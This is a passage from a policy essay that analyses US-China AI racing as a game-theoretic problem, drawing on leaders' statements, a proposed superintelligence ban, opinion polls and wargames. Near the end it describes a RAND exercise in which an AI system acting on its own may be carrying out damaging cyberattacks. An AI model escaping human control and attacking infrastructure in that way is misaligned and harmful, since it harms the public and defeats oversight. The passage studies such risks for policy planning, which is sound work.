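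Bessent added that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own supply. If so, Beijing is accepting slower progress now so that it can eventually be more independent. A government that expected the race to end within a year or two would probably buy every chip it could get. But Chinese companies may have other sources, including the rented chips that Washington is trying to cut off.

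### What Trump's statements imply

Trump's public position changed several times in ten weeks. On 13 September he warned against slowing AI but did not rule out some guardrails (Duster (2026), in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). The next day he dismissed the push for guardrails and wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026)). If he meant what he said, his later statements imply different games:

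| Date in 2026 | Trump's position | Ranking it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Leave AI "exactly where it is" | Deadlock |
| 29 September | Governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies | Deadlock |
| Early November | Guardrails are acceptable if they do not leave the US far behind China | S is very low, and R may be above P |
| 19 November | Minimal guardrails are good, but global rules that constrain AI are not | R is above P for weak limits only |

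Trump's clearest refusal came four days after the Washington summit ended. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports him saying that cooperation with Xi would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones. He also said that the United States was ahead of China and every other country, and that he wanted to "keep it that way". If he expected China to obey shared rules and still preferred a race, he ranked mutual racing (P) above mutual restraint (R), as in a deadlock game. But if he expected China to cheat, he was comparing P with the payoff from holding back alone (S), and would refuse even in an assurance game.

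Trump's November condition, reported in Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), is closer to what an assurance game predicts. But "I don't mind guardrails" falls short of an offer, because he did not say what the United States would do if China also held back. A guardrail that preserved the American lead would satisfy his condition, but Beijing might find it unacceptable for the same reason.

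Trump may also have been speaking to voters, since he made the remark within days of the midterm elections, in which his party lost heavily. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that ten days later, in Shenzhen, he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. At home, the main federal review remained voluntary. Under a June 2026 executive order, the government asks developers to submit certain frontier models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

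A Chinese official trying to estimate how likely the United States is to hold back would find little here to rely on.

### Xi's call for human control

Xi has been much more consistent. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 already called for AI to stay under human control. It also opposed exclusive blocs and technological barriers, mainly a reference to American export controls. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, the kind of global governance that Kratsios rejects. After the Washington summit, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)).

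The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, also treats loss of control as a risk that developers should guard against. In the RAND model's terms, Beijing appears to think that the cost c is above zero, but the framework does not show whether it thinks c is large enough to outweigh the gain from coming first.

Other documents show how much China hopes to gain from AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Because the plan is about using AI widely, China could still pursue it under a limit on training more powerful models. A moratorium that stopped companies from improving their products would be harder to reconcile with the plan.

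"Human control" is also easy for a government to support when it is behind. Supporting it does not commit China to any pace of development, and a Chinese company could double its training every few months while claiming to respect it. In his reported remarks at the two summits, Xi did not offer to slow Chinese development if the United States slowed its own. He would have given up little by making such an offer if he expected Trump to refuse, just as Pakistan gave up little by making its nuclear offers to India. The lack of an offer is therefore some evidence against an assurance game, though Xi may have seen no point in offering something Trump had publicly rejected in advance.

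### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The strongest American proposal for restraint is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The American magazine Reason objects, in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), that the definition is too broad. If Reason is right, the act would also give up many commercial gains that a narrow ban on superintelligence could preserve.

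Congress can directly bind only developers within reach of American law, so the effect of a pause depends heavily on when it starts and what could end it. A pause that began regardless of what other countries did would be unilateral restraint, and the United States would get R or S depending on China's response. A pause that began only when China accepted an equivalent one would be a conditional offer of the kind an assurance game predicts. Congress could also start a pause at once and let it lapse if China kept racing, which would limit the loss. In each case, Beijing could at least read the terms in a statute, which is harder to abandon than a president's remark.

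In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Governments might find this kind of restraint the easiest to support, because it targets the main source of a lasting first-mover advantage and would leave most existing products on sale. Enforcing it would be much harder, because AI already writes most of the leading companies' code and a regulator would have to decide which of that work counts as self-improvement.

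Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Trump could veto them, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. The act shows that some American politicians would accept a pause, but it is weak evidence of the preferences of the government that would have to negotiate one.

### What polls can show about conditional restraint

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, reported by KSL, found that 55% of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development, and about 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Neither question specified what China would do, so someone who wants a mutual slowdown and someone who wants the United States to stop whatever China does would both have answered yes to the first.

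In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington research group, about four in five Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if they slowed development. A similar share thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people must have held both views. They may want rules that preserve an American lead, or they may not have considered that the two goals could conflict.

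A better poll would ask separately about a pause by the United States alone and a pause that China matches. Even that would leave out the comparison that separates an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma. Three questions would be needed, and people with each ranking would answer them as follows:

| Question | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a pause by both countries better than a race? | Yes | Yes | No |
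| Should the United States pause if China does not? | No | No | No |
| If China has certainly paused, should the United States pause too? | Yes | No | No |

A majority could support a matched pause and still want to take advantage of one. Pollsters would also have to make the third question believable, since many respondents would not accept that China had stopped.

Public concern about AI would probably put more pressure on Washington than on Beijing. In an Ipsos survey that Stanford University's AI Index cited in 2025, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Such surveys mainly reach urban people with internet access in China, and Xi does not face an election. But the results suggest that a Chinese leader who wanted restraint would first have to persuade a hopeful public, while many American voters are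 already worried.

### Crisis games and role-play

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises what facilitators learned from 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising over four years. Unlike poll respondents, who only give opinions, players act out the whole race, in teams representing the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. In each round they invest in new capabilities or safety, negotiate with each other and sometimes act in secret. Facilitators decide the outcomes, partly with dice.

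Races between the teams were often destabilising, and companies' interests often clashed with those of their governments. Players regularly reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Cyberattacks and theft mattered greatly because a team that could steal a rival's model did not need to match its research. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

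These patterns are plausible but do not show which game real governments are in. The designers decided how dangerous careless development would be and how much the winner would gain, which largely determined whether T was above R. The facilitators report recurring impressions rather than a controlled comparison of sessions. People who agree to spend hours on a game about AI risk may also worry more about that risk than a typical cabinet minister does.

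In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior American national security officials who must advise the president after an event involving very advanced AI. They then consider how the government could have prepared better. In a scenario called Robot Insurgency, the officials face damaging cyberattacks and do not know whether a foreign state or an AI system acting on its own is responsible. Their response depends heavily on the answer, because retaliation makes sense against a hostile state, while dealing with a runaway system might require help from other countries, including China.

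The two governments say they are building their incident channel for this situation. An exercise can show American officials that they have no agreed way to ask China what happened, or no reason to believe its reply, but it cannot show how China would behave, because the scenario's writers choose China's moves.

Researchers could learn more about the payoffs by running role-play as an experiment. They could tell half of the groups that inspectors had confirmed a Chinese pause and the other half that China was still racing, then ask both whether to continue. If groups that knew of the pause still chose to race, more trust would not have been enough to stop them. Real leaders might decide differently with their own careers and countries at risk, but the experiment would at least test whether experienced officials prefer mutual restraint to winning alone.
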